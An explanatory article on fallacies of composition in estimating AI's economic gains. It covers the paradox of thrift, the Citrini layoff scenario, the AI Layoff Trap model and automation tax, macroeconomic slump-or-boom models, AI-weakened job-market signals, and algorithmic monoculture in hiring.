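# Fallacies of composition in reasoning about AI productivity and welfare gains

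## What a fallacy of composition is and how it can arise with AI

A fallacy of composition is the error of inferring that what is true of each part is true of the whole. In the usual illustration, one person in a crowd stands on tiptoe and sees more of the show, but if everyone does it, nobody sees any better and everyone's legs get tired. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Fred Hirsch's book *Social Limits to Growth*, sets the scene at a circus, while Shirvani's *Fallacy of Composition in Economics* has people climbing on chairs in a crowded room. The spectator is right that he sees better as long as the others stay as they were. The mistake is to calculate the crowd's total gain by multiplying his gain by the number of people.

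People can reason the same way about AI, multiplying the average worker's gain across the whole economy. In experiments, researchers have given AI tools to some workers and measured how much faster or better they do particular tasks. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026), a policy brief from the AI and Society Institute, puts the usual gain at 14 to 40%. National productivity statistics show much smaller gains so far, and delay may explain some of the gap. But even without any delay, there would be no general reason to expect a whole economy to gain as much as the average participant did, because nearly everything around the participants stayed the same during the experiments.

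Logicians named the fallacy of composition long before economists took it up. Richard Whately wrote in *Elements of Logic* (1826) that "there is no Fallacy more common, or more likely to deceive". Finocchiaro (2014), who quotes this passage in *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality*, finds that writers since then have used the term in three senses. The first is reasoning from "each" to "all". A bus burns more petrol than a car, but it doesn't follow that all buses together burn more than all cars. The second is assuming that a whole has a property because its parts do, such as concluding that a machine is light because its components are. The third, which is the sense that matters in economics, is assuming that what is true for one member of a group would be true for all of them. For example, someone sees that one farmer gains by grazing cattle on common land and concludes that all the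 farmers would gain if they all did so.

Reasoning from part to whole is sometimes valid. Ten crates that weigh 20 kilograms each weigh 200 kilograms together. Finocchiaro cites a rule from the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst that a property carries over only if it is absolute rather than relative and the whole is a plain collection with no internal structure. Having a better view than other people is a relative property. An economy has a lot of structure, because the people in it are one another's customers, suppliers and rivals.

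### The paradox of thrift

Saving is the classic economic example. A family that spends less than it earns grows richer, but it doesn't follow that a nation of frugal families will too. Bernard Mandeville rejected that inference as early as 1714, in *The Fable of the Bees*. He thought it "an error" to imagine, as some people did, that the English would be much richer if they were as frugal as some of their neighbours. Geerolf's lecture slides *The Paradox of Thrift* (2020) reproduce the passage.

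Keynes worked out the argument in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). A household that cuts its spending hardly affects its own income, but it reduces someone else's. As Robinson (1937) explained to students in *Introduction to the Theory of Employment*, "One man's expenditure provides other men's incomes". If every household cuts back at once, every household's income falls, so their attempt to save more fails.

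In a hypothetical economy, firms invest 20 a year whatever happens, and households spend 80% of their income and save the rest. Total income Y is household spending plus investment, so Y = 0.8Y + 20, which gives an income of 100 and saving of 20. If every household then decides to save a quarter of its income instead of a fifth, the equation becomes Y = 0.75Y + 20, and income falls to 80. A quarter of 80 is 20, so households save the same total as before, but their income is a fifth lower.

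All of this depends on investment staying at 20. Geerolf's slides contrast it with the neoclassical view, in which more saving always becomes more investment, so a thrifty nation builds more machines and does not slump. Robinson doubted this because firms buy machines when they expect customers, and households that stop buying give them no reason to expect any. The paradox therefore applies to an economy with idle workers and plant, and one household's accounts can't show how often real economies are in that state. Keynes drew the wider lesson in his preface to the French edition of 1939, where he argued that economists had made important mistakes by extending to the whole system conclusions that were correct for one part in isolation.

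### Terms for measuring gains

A household that plans its saving around a given income is doing what economists call partial equilibrium analysis, which holds prices, wages and everyone else's behaviour fixed. General equilibrium analysis lets all of these adjust. Partial analysis suits one small household, and usually one small firm.

Work on AI often uses two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of measured labour and capital combined. A company that buys servers and gets more output from the same staff has raised its labour productivity, but its TFP has risen only if output grew faster than its combined inputs.

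Neither measure shows who benefits. Economists use surplus for that, which is what people gain from trade. The buyer gains the difference between what the purchase is worth to them and its price, and the seller gains the difference between the price and their costs. Suppose a client would pay up to $50 for a translated page and buys it for $30 from a translator whose costs, including the value of their time, are $20. The client gains $20 and the translator gains $10, so the surplus is $30. Welfare is broader than surplus and means how well off people are, including things GDP leaves out, such as free time or anxiety about work.

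One person's choice can affect other people through an externality or a price effect. An externality is an unpriced cost or benefit that falls on people other than the chooser, such as the grass that one farmer's cow takes from the neighbours' cows. A price effect changes other people's incomes only through market prices. In well-functioning markets, it moves gains between people without destroying them.

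### Four ways in which gains fail to add up

Some gains cancel out because they are positional, meaning that they come from being ahead of others and disappear when the others catch up. A shop that uses AI to write better product listings rises in the search results until its competitors use AI too, since there is still only one top place. If its extra sales came from those competitors, its revenue rose but the total did not, which economists call business stealing. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) distinguishes two sources of such contests. Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods", meant scarce things in fixed or nearly fixed supply. If three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three best-qualified applicants, however well qualified the rest become. The economist Robert Frank means things that people value largely by comparison, such as a smart suit. Either is enough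 to make people compete, and the competition can use more resources than the gains are worth. Hirsch's example was the lengthening obstacle course, in which people spend more years in education to reach jobs that once required fewer. Few real contests are purely positional, though. Better listings may also help buyers find what they want, and that benefit remains when every shop has them.

Other gains pass to someone else through prices. When AI halves the time a translation takes, the first translators to use it earn more per page, but once all of them use it, competition lowers the price and their clients get the saving. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a page in the figures above from $20 to $10. A lone adopter still charges $30 and makes $20 instead of $10. When everyone has the tool and the price falls to $20, the translator makes $10 again, while the client's gain rises from $20 to $30.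 Total surplus rises from $30 to $40, an increase equal to the lone adopter's gain. Multiplying that gain across the profession would therefore give the right total, at least for the pages people were already buying, but would credit it to translators instead of their clients.

A third group of gains uses up a shared resource. Once most job applicants send letters written by AI, employers can learn less about an applicant from their letter. An older example is a pasture shared by eleven farmers. Suppose an extra cow earns its owner $100 but costs each of the other ten farmers $12 in lost grazing. Each farmer gains by adding a cow, but if all eleven do, each loses $120 because of the other farmers' cows and ends up $20 worse off.

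Finally, gains can be diluted because other steps in the work or other sectors of the economy limit final output. A programmer who writes code twice as fast with AI delivers little more software if colleagues review and test it at the old pace. If a task takes a fifth of all working hours, doubling its speed cuts the hours needed for the same output from 100 to 90, which raises labour productivity by 11%. Even if the task took no time at all, productivity would rise by only 25%. (Hulten's theorem, which weights gains by the size of the activity, applies this calculation to a whole economy.) New work may also reduce the saving. Hazan cites a 2026 study by the software company Workday in which checking and correcting AI output took up 37 to 40% of the time that the AI had saved. Dilution can be temporary. Electric motors arrived in factories in the 1880s but, by the economic historian Paul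 David's account, raised aggregate productivity measurably only in the 1920s, after owners had replaced multi-storey buildings laid out around steam-driven shafts with single-storey ones.

Much of the confusion in arguments about AI comes from mixing price effects with externalities. The two can look alike if one considers only the adopters. The translators have a powerful new tool but earn no more per page than before, and the farmers have more cows but less money. In both cases, everyone adopted and the adopters appear to have gained nothing. But the translators' clients received the gain from the new tool, while no one received the milk the farmers lost. Distinguishing the cases requires looking at people other than the adopters, which studies of adopters seldom do.

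The claim that price effects are harmless assumes that markets work well. If displaced translators stay unemployed, or if one dominant agency keeps the price at $30 and the extra pages never get translated, output is lost as well as moved. Models in which each firm automates and all firms lose customers depend on a market failure of this kind. Price effects can also lower welfare without changing surplus, as may well happen when a dollar passes from a struggling freelancer to a large corporation.

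### Errors in the opposite direction

Adding up the gains of individual AI users can also understate the total gain. If the price of translation falls from $30 to $20 a page, a publisher can bring out books that nobody would have translated at the higher price, and translators' accounts don't include the extra work this creates for printers and booksellers. Ideas spread even further because they don't wear out with use, as a pasture does. If one laboratory works out a better method with AI's help, a hundred others can copy it. The first laboratory loses its lead, which was a positional gain, but the knowledge remains, so the laboratory's profit understates what the discovery was worth.

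The lump-of-labour fallacy, a separate mistake that arises from worries about jobs, treats the total amount of work as fixed, so that every task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people. *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), an essay from the economics newsletter Economic Forces, counters it with the example of cash machines. By the fallacy's reasoning, they should have eliminated bank tellers' jobs. Instead, they made branches cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. One example shows only that such an outcome is possible, but that is enough to refute the claim that job losses follow from arithmetic alone.

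The essay criticizes a Citrini Research scenario in which AI pushes unemployment above 10% by 2028. The scenario seems to warn against the fallacy of composition, since each firm's layoffs make sense for that firm but together they wreck the economy. Economic Forces argues that inferring economy-wide job losses from one firm's layoffs is itself a fallacy of composition, because it considers only the firm and its former staff and ignores changes in prices and in everyone else's spending. When a software company in the scenario loses revenue, its customers' costs fall, and they can spend that money on something else.

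This is a good objection to the claim that a slump must follow, but a weaker basis for a forecast. The essay relies partly on an accounting identity, that every dollar of output is a dollar of income to someone. This rules out Citrini's "Ghost GDP", output that supposedly never circulates. It doesn't rule out a slump, since in the thrift example output equals income at both 100 and 80. The essay also appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that people do best at whatever they give up least to do. Suppose AI is 100 times better than people at coding and 10 times better at in-person care. To replace one hour of human care, AI gives up coding that would take a person ten hours, while a human carer gives up only one hour of coding. It therefore makes sense to leave care to people. But this holds only while AI capacity is scarce enough that using it for one task means not using it for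 another. The essay also concedes that wages in such work may fall.

A gain for the whole also doesn't guarantee a gain for each person in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* pairs composition with its reverse, the fallacy of division, and gives the example of an excellent research team whose members may not all be excellent researchers. Similarly, an economy can add more jobs than it loses while a 50-year-old translator never again earns as much as she used to.

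### What a study holds fixed

Keynes ended his chapter on saving by noting that someone whose purchases are small relative to the market can safely ignore their effect on his own income, but "it makes nonsense to neglect it when we come to aggregate demand". Evidence about AI needs the same care. Giving a tool to a few hundred workers in a labour market of millions leaves wages, prices, rivals' tools and readers' trust roughly unchanged. This is good practice because it isolates the tool's effect, and it gives a sound estimate of what happens when one more worker adopts it. Before adding such estimates up, researchers need to ask what each study held fixed that would change if everyone adopted the tool.

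## Models in which each firm automates and all firms lose customers

In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario of mass unemployment, written as a memo from June 2028. Brady (2026) summarized its premise as AI that is "fantastic for profits and disastrous for demand". Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, and his co-author, the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, opened the memo by calling it "a scenario, not a prediction" (reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the memo had helped push down share prices that week, perhaps the first time a work of fiction had done so.

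In the scenario in Citrini (2026), companies replace office staff with AI agents, and profits rise at first. A product manager on $180,000 a year loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. So many others do the same that pay falls for the people who were already driving. Professionals who still have jobs save more in case they lose them too. The top tenth of earners do more than half of consumer spending in the United States, and in the scenario a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. People draw on their savings, which hides the damage for two or three quarters. After that, the economy enters a recession, and loans to software companies start to default.

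The essay presents this as a story, with numbers chosen to fit. It does not explain why firms that could foresee the collapse would keep automating.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) addresses that question with a formal model in which N identical firms sell the same good. Each firm has the same number of tasks, with one worker per task, and chooses what share of the tasks to automate with AI. A worker costs the wage w and AI costs c, so the firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. It automates the easy tasks first, and each further task is harder to integrate. Automating a share α has an integration cost of kα²/2 per task-position, where k measures the friction.

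The workers are also customers, and they spend a share λ of their income on the firms' good. A worker who loses her job recovers a share η of her pay through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes spending of

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

Competition divides the remaining spending equally among the firms, so the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N of the loss and its rivals bear the rest.

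A firm automates tasks until the integration cost of the next one, kα, equals the firm's gain from automating it, s − ℓ/N, so it automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the firms chose together to maximise their combined profits, they would count the whole loss of spending, ℓ, and automate only (s − ℓ)/k. The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. These formulas apply when both shares lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, workers spend half their income on the good, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, k is 1 and there are five firms. Automating a task saves the firm 0.7. The displaced worker loses 0.7 in income and so spends 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 less on the good, and the automating firm bears a fifth of that loss, or 0.07. Each firm therefore automates 0.70 − 0.07 = 0.63, or 63%, of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35, or 35%. The gains in profit over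 no automation are as follows.

| | Share of tasks automated | Gain to each automating firm, per task-position |
|---|---|---|
| One firm automates alone | 63% | 0.198 |
| All five automate, each for itself | 63% | 0.022 |
| All five follow the joint optimum | 35% | 0.061 |
| Very many firms automate, each for itself | 70% | 0 |

A firm that automates alone gains 0.198, and each of its four rivals loses 0.044. When all five automate, each firm still gains 0.198 from its own automation but loses 0.044 to each of the other four, for a net gain of 0.022. Multiplying the lone firm's gain by five would give nine times the actual total.

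Foresight doesn't help the firms, because each loses the same 0.176 to its rivals' automation whatever it does itself. A firm that held back would still suffer that loss and would also give up the gain from automating. Automating 63% of tasks is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each firm's best choice whatever the others choose. Competition makes the firms' problem worse. A monopolist would stop at 35%, because all the lost customers would be its own.

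All five firms still come out slightly ahead in this example, but they would lose outright if AI were only a little cheaper than people. Suppose AI costs 0.8 per task and there is no friction. Each firm saves 0.2 on each task it automates and bears 0.07 of the lost spending, so it automates everything. Together the firms lose 0.35 of spending for every 0.2 they save, so each ends up 0.15 per task worse off than if none had automated. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

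### Why better AI widens the gap

AI can improve by becoming cheaper or by producing more, and the two have different effects in the model. If the cost of AI falls from 0.3 to 0.2 per task, firms automate 73% of tasks and the joint optimum rises to 45%, so the gap between them stays at 28 percentage points.

If AI produces more per task than a person does, the gap grows, because a firm that automates has more to sell than its rivals and takes a larger share of customers' spending. This business stealing cancels out once every firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call it a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

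In the five-firm example, suppose that AI produces 20% more per task than a worker and that customers from outside the sector spend 1 per task-position. The formulas then give an automation rate of about 80%, while the joint optimum stays at 35%, and each firm ends up about 0.04 worse off than with no automation. But the firms' customers get 16% more goods for 19% less money, so the firms' losses are evidently a poor guide to the effect on everyone.

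### The automation tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies and find that only a tax on each automated task closes the gap. The others close it partly or not at all, because they do too little to change what a firm gains by automating one more task.

A universal basic income adds the same amount to spending whatever firms do. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of any profit, so a firm's best choice stays the same. Sharing profits with workers returns some money to the firms' customers, but even if firms in the example handed over all their profits, automation would fall only from 63% to 58%. A pact among four of the five firms would cut its members' automation to 42%, but each member would gain by breaking it. Retraining narrows the gap by raising η.

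The tax charges each firm for the harm it does to the others, which in the example is four fifths of 0.35, or 0.28 per task. The firm's gain from automating falls to 0.70 − 0.28 − 0.07 = 0.35, and the firm stops automating at the joint optimum. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed such charges for externalities. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the idea within an older debate on robot taxes, which was mostly about whether tax systems favour machines over workers and how governments could replace lost tax revenue from wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose their tax for a different purpose, to reduce the harm firms do to one another, so it would be worth having even if the government needed no money and cared only about firms' profits.

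The claim that "only" a tax works applies to the six remedies the authors compared. A subsidy of 0.28 for each task that a firm leaves with a person would change its decision by the same amount, but the government would have to fund it. Either policy requires officials to observe how much each firm has automated. The authors think officials could estimate this from procurement and payroll records. They also warn that a country acting alone might push automation abroad.

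The right tax rate also depends on η. If displaced workers find equally well-paid work, η is 1, no spending disappears and the right tax is zero. If they find better-paid work, each firm's automation brings its rivals customers, firms automate too little, and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect η to stay below 1 because workers who lost their jobs in past layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. But η in the model depends on the change in all workers' income, including that of people whom other firms hire because of the new technology, so inferring it from the losses of laid-off workers is again reasoning from part to whole.

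### Lost goods or lost money

In the baseline model, a firm produces the same quantity whether or not its tasks are automated, and sells all of it. When spending falls, the price falls until everything sells. At 63% automation, the five firms receive 0.22 less per task-position for the same goods. Displaced workers buy fewer goods, and customers who kept their incomes get more for their money.

That fall in price is by itself only a price effect, but it counts as a loss in the joint optimum, which maximises the firms' profits much as a cartel would. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also show that workers earn less at 63% than at 35%, but they are again comparing money incomes. When they discuss more productive AI, they acknowledge that their measure understates the gain in real consumption, and they do not claim that better AI makes people worse off overall.

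The baseline contains a real loss, which comes from idle workers. At 63% automation, running the AI takes resources worth 0.19 per task-position, and integrating it takes another 0.20. If displaced workers' new pay reflects what they produce, their new jobs yield 0.19. The sector produces no more than before, so the economy is 0.20 worse off, assuming that the price of AI reflects its real cost and that the workers' free time is worth nothing to them. If they had all found work as productive as their old jobs, that work would have yielded 0.63 and the economy would have been 0.24 better off. Whether automation creates or destroys wealth in this model thus depends mainly on how many displaced workers find new work, which the authors assume rather than derive.

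A related difficulty is that the model has a single sector, and workers can spend half their income on one sector's goods only if that sector covers a large part of the economy. In a real industry such as customer support, the staff buy little of what their employers sell, so ℓ is close to zero, and supermarkets and landlords lose the revenue instead. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many sectors would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in each sector would reduce spending in the others. But such a model would also include sectors where displaced workers might find jobs and customers might spend what they save.

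The baseline also assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing on the good, but an extension lets them spend some of their profits on it. If they spent half, as workers do with their wages, firms in the example would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%. The gap would close only if owners spent all their profits on the good. The extension still treats the money that firms pay for AI as lost to the sector, even though someone receives it.

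In another extension of the model, wages fall, which makes automation less attractive and narrows the gap. At a wage of 0.5 in the example, firms would automate 16.5% of tasks and the joint optimum would be 2.5%. The authors don't regard this as a cure, since workers would still have less to spend, through low pay instead of job loss. In a further extension, new firms enter the market or unprofitable ones leave until the rest roughly break even. This determines the number of firms, but each firm still ignores the customers that others lose when it automates.

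### Say's law and the replies to Citrini

The critics of the Citrini scenario mostly asked where the money goes. Their argument comes from Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. According to this law, producing goods generates the income to buy them, so demand can't fall short across the whole economy for long.

In Citrini's scenario, labour's share of national income drops from 56% to 46%. Economic Forces points out that those ten points go to owners of capital, who spend part of them on consumption and save the rest, which funds investment. The scenario itself has companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which creates demand for builders, chips and electricity. The newsletter also disputes Citrini's claim that the spiral of layoffs has "no natural brake". It argues that prices act as a brake, because people buy more of a service when AI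 makes it cheaper. About half of all jobs are also outside white-collar work, in places such as hospitals and building sites that can't replace their staff within a year.

Barro's *Good Things Are Good* also argues that the scenario makes little sense. It quotes the economist Brad DeLong, who objected that nothing in the memo explains why productivity gains "that boost most people's real incomes" would make consumption collapse. DeLong's objection assumes the point in dispute, since in the scenario most of the gains go to a few people. Fortune (2026) reported a rebuttal by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities, who used current economic data to argue against the scenario. Data showing that no spiral had begun by early 2026 cannot rule out one beginning by 2028.

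The accounting behind Say's law is sound but, as the paradox of thrift shows, it doesn't guarantee full employment. Falling prices can't be relied on to prevent a slump either if wages fall with them. A household whose income drops by a fifth still owes the same mortgage payment, so it can buy less with what remains even if shop prices also fall by a fifth. The replies therefore show that layoffs lead to a slump only if something also stops the money firms save from being spent.

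### Slump or boom

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, worked out when that happens, using a model of a whole economy with a central bank. In the model, workers spend everything they earn. Capital owners are richer and save much of their income, partly because they like to hold wealth. AI increases the number of tasks machines can do, which raises the amount the economy could produce but moves income from workers to capital owners.

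Suppose output is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to capital owners. Workers spend all 60, so firms can sell everything only if capital owners' consumption and firms' investment add up to 40. In the model, that sum stays at 40 as long as the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) doesn't change. AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. Capital's income must still equal 40, which is 43% of 93, so output falls to 93, although the economy could have produced 110. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53. This is the paradox of thrift again, with capital's share of income in place of the saving rate.

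Fornaro and Wolf call the result a "paradox of productivity". Each firm automates to cut its costs and sell more, but when all do so, even those that automated may sell less. The economy loses real goods because people are out of work and output is lower. In the Layoff Trap's baseline, by contrast, the sector still produces as much as before.

The central bank can prevent the slump by setting interest rates to keep everyone employed. Output then rises to 110 in the long run. Workers receive only 57% of it, but that is about 63, up from the 60 they started with. They do worse at first, because labour's share falls at once while firms need time to build the new machines. The technology and the shift in income shares are the same as in the slump, so one couldn't tell from firms' decisions to automate alone which outcome would follow.

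Monetary policy may not always be able to maintain full employment. In the early years, automation reduces firms' demand for workers, so full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept some inflation or some unemployment. After the investment boom ends, workers spend little, so full employment requires very low interest rates. If the required rate is below zero, the central bank can't reach it, and the slump happens anyway. Fornaro and Wolf find this in a simulation where safe bonds initially yield only 0.5% after inflation.

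To help the central bank, they propose that governments subsidise wages or cut taxes on labour. This lowers firms' costs, which holds down inflation, and raises workers' income, which supports demand. The subsidy they study is too small to change which tasks firms automate, so the economy keeps the productivity gain. An automation tax would waste some of that gain if the central bank could maintain full employment without it. The case for such a tax is stronger if interest rates have already reached their floor.

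Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump. They describe their choice of numbers as highly speculative, and they chose the 10% rise in potential output as a compromise between much lower and much higher estimates. They also note that if people expected AI to speed up growth for years, firms might invest more and capital owners spend more, so demand could rise without any help.

### Formal replies to the Layoff Trap

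Later models change the Layoff Trap's assumptions one or two at a time. In *The Reverse Big Push*, Banerjee and Wang (2026) consider a region where all service firms, such as law offices and design studios, already use AI. Each firm either keeps a full team to work with the AI or replaces part of the team with it. Clients pay more for a full team's work, so a firm that keeps one has more left from each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But it has to pay the full team's salaries even when business is slow.

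Suppose that a firm with a full team keeps 90% of its sales revenue after AI fees and has a payroll of 50, while an automated firm keeps 70% and has a payroll of 20. If all firms keep their teams, local wages are high and each firm sells 160. Each then earns 94, and a firm that automated alone would earn 92. If all firms automate, each sells only 140. Each then earns 78, and a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn 76. No firm gains by changing course alone in either situation, but all firms earn more when they all keep their teams.

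In the Layoff Trap, a firm automates regardless of what its rivals do, so the tax must stay in place unless displaced workers' prospects improve. In Banerjee and Wang's model, a firm with a team wants to keep it as long as enough other firms keep theirs. Banerjee and Wang therefore propose a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams, which costs the public nothing and ends once the teams are back. If too few teams are left and rebuilding them would cost too much, the best policy is to let automation continue.

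The double outcome can still occur when wages are flexible, though it is less common, and local ownership can even make it more common, because AI fees leave the region whoever owns the firms. The result depends on human teams adding enough quality to give firms a better margin, an advantage that could shrink as AI improves. It also depends on looking at a single region. The fees that leave one city are income for someone elsewhere, so adding up the losses of many such cities would overstate the loss to the country. A country's central bank can also respond to a fall in total spending, whereas a region can't change the national interest rate.

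*The Capability Transfer* (2026) adds skill loss to the Layoff Trap model. The more a firm automates, the harder it is for its former workers to find new jobs. If all firms are alike, skill loss changes neither the automation rates nor the right tax. If some firms automate more than others, the total loss is larger.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy with no shortage of customers, because prices adjust until everything sells. Households save in case they lose their skills. Automation can still reduce consumption in the long run if it makes existing equipment obsolete, pushes workers into low-skilled jobs and enriches only a few owners. Consumption rises when productivity gains are larger, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is wider.

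The pessimistic case rests on strong assumptions. Firms in it choose an automation level of roughly 0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1. At that level, productivity is about 9% higher, but equipment wears out or becomes obsolete at 18.5% a year instead of 6%. Bayraktar calls this case a stress test rather than a central estimate, and he does not claim that firms automate more than is efficient. He places the United States near the boundary between the two cases, using rough American data on AI adoption, investment, incomes and share ownership.

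## Models in which AI use weakens signals, variety and shared knowledge

Employers learn about applicants from their cover letters, and programmers learn from answers that other people have posted on public forums. AI can save people the effort of writing either, but it may leave less for others to learn from. Economists and computer scientists have modeled when that loss outweighs the effort saved.

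### Signals that become too cheap

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can learn about a quality they can't observe. They look for a signal, an observable act that reveals the quality because it is easier for people who have that quality. Spence's example was education, but a letter of application can work the same way.

Suppose half of all workers are able and worth 100 to an employer, the other half are weaker and worth 60, and competition makes employers pay each worker's expected worth. Writing a good application letter takes effort worth 10 to an able worker and 50 to a weaker one. If employers pay 100 to those who send a good letter and 60 to everyone else, able workers write one and are left with 90 after subtracting the effort. Weaker workers would be left with only 50, so they don't write one and accept 60, and employers can tell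 from the letters exactly who is able.

Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a good letter to 2 for everyone. Weaker workers start sending good letters too, so employers can no longer tell the groups apart, and pay settles at the average of 80. Nobody gains by leaving the letter out, as long as employers take a missing letter as a sign of a weaker worker.

| What a worker keeps | Able | Weaker | Average |
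|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| If that worker alone uses AI | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| If everyone uses AI | 78 | 78 | 78 |

A worker who is the only one to use AI gains 23 on average. When everyone uses it, able workers lose 12 and weaker workers gain 18, so the average gain is 3. This gain comes entirely from saved effort, because the average effort workers put into letters falls from 5 to 2. They produce as much as before, so most of the change is a transfer from able workers to weaker ones.

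Losing the signal therefore lowers the total only if worse matching reduces output by more than the effort saved. Suppose able workers produce 100 in demanding jobs but only 92 in ordinary ones, and employers who can't identify them put everyone in ordinary jobs. Average output falls to 76, and workers keep an average of 74, down from 75. If able workers produced more than 94 in ordinary jobs, the average worker would still gain.

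### A higher bar for standing out

In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026), AI can also lower welfare even though employers still learn exactly who is able, because easier imitation raises the quality that able people must produce to stand out.

Suppose the letters in the example above vary in quality. Weaker workers won't imitate a letter that would cost them at least 40, the difference in pay. Before AI, each unit of quality costs able workers 10 and weaker workers 50, so 0.8 units are enough, and able workers spend 8. If AI, sold at cost, reduces these unit costs to 4 and 5, able workers need 8 units and spend 32. They keep 68, weaker workers still keep 60, and the average falls from 76 to 64. This happens because AI makes quality cheaper for everyone but removes most of able workers' relative advantage in producing it. In this example, workers are much worse off on average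 with a weakened signal than with a useless one.

Vaccari's model also includes the companies that sell the AI. A company can profit from improving its tool for weaker applicants even if they never buy it, because the threat of imitation forces abler applicants to buy more. In one numerical example, such improvements raise the quality needed to stand out by 17% and lower welfare compared with unimproved tools, though applicants still use fewer resources than they would without AI. Competition between sellers doesn't necessarily help, because when rivals sell the same tool at cost, imitation is cheaper than under a monopoly and able applicants spend more resources on standing out.

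Membership fees can have the opposite effect, leading both groups to send the same application. Weaker applicants save more effort by using AI, so they subscribe first. Over some range, they can then improve an application with less effort than an able applicant working unaided, so a slightly better application no longer proves ability. As in the Spence example, this can raise welfare if the saving in effort exceeds the cost of developing the tool plus the loss from misjudging people.

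These results depend on employers being unable to see who used AI, and on applications having no value except as signals. Evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial, can remove the problem. If trials alone deter imitators, nobody needs to buy AI to stand out. But smaller increases in testing can leave employers knowing less. In another of Vaccari's examples, more testing shrinks the market for selling AI to able applicants, so the company sells to weaker ones instead.

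*AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) drops the assumption that the work is useless. In its model, early-career work reveals ability, builds skills that later employers pay for, and may be valuable in itself. Even before AI, workers put in more effort than they would if employers could see their ability. Once workers can pass off AI output as their own, the less able buy some or all of what they submit, which raises the standard for abler workers. The most able workers buy nothing and, unless AI is very cheap, work harder than before. Workers who buy AI output put in less effort and so build less skill.

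Who gains from AI depends on how much others value the work. A student's essay has almost no value to anyone once a teacher has marked it. In the model's main case, where employers still learn everyone's ability, no student gains from AI being available, and any overall gain goes to the AI industry. When people want the output itself, as they might with a song or an article, AI makes everyone better off if it is cheap enough.

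Vaccari treats ability as fixed, so the danger is wasted effort. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, people can also put in too little effort. If AI is abundant and workers can sell their own output on the side, what they submit to employers no longer depends on how hard they work, and they neglect skills that would have benefited them later.

### Two employers and one algorithm

Employers also use AI to read applications. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that employers can hire worse people when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than their own recruiters. In the paper's main model, two employers hire one person each, in random order. Each ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm, and hires the highest-ranked person still available.

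In a simplified case, two employers are hiring from a pool with one exceptional candidate and the rest ordinary. Each employer's recruiter identifies her half the time, independently of the other. An algorithm identifies her 70% of the time, but it gives both employers the same ranking, so if it misses her, both employers do.

| Who ranks the candidates | Chance that each employer hires her | Chance that she is hired |
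|---|---|---|
| Two recruiters | 37.5% | 75% |
| One recruiter, one algorithm | 32.5% with the recruiter, 52.5% with the algorithm | 85% |
| The algorithm for both | 35% | 70% |

With two recruiters, the first employer to choose hires the candidate half the time. When it misses her, the second has an even chance of noticing her, which adds 25 percentage points to her chance of being hired. With a shared algorithm, the second employer has no such chance, because it uses the same ranking that led the first to miss her.

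Each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. Switching from a recruiter to the algorithm raises its chance of hiring her from 37.5% to 52.5% if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 32.5% to 35% if its rival uses the algorithm. So both adopt it, and both are worse off than when neither had it. Doubling the lone adopter's gain would predict a 30-point rise in the chance that someone hires her, but that chance falls by 5 points.

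This happens only within a limited range of accuracy. If the algorithm recognised her more than 75% of the time, both employers would be better off sharing it. Below about 67%, an employer whose rival used the algorithm would prefer its own recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under a standard model of ranking errors, such a range exists however good the recruiters are. Under another standard model, sharing a ranking has no effect, because the second name on a shared list is as good a choice as the first available name on a fresh one. With some patterns of error, sharing a ranking is even better than having two equally accurate ones.

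The losses they calculate are modest. In one example, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower than with recruiters. In another, with three employers, the value of the average hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when each employer chooses for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of sources of advice would achieve, for any number of employers and sources. The result assumes that every source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly, and that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan had shown that if some workers can cost more than they produce, a shared algorithm can turn a total gain into a loss.

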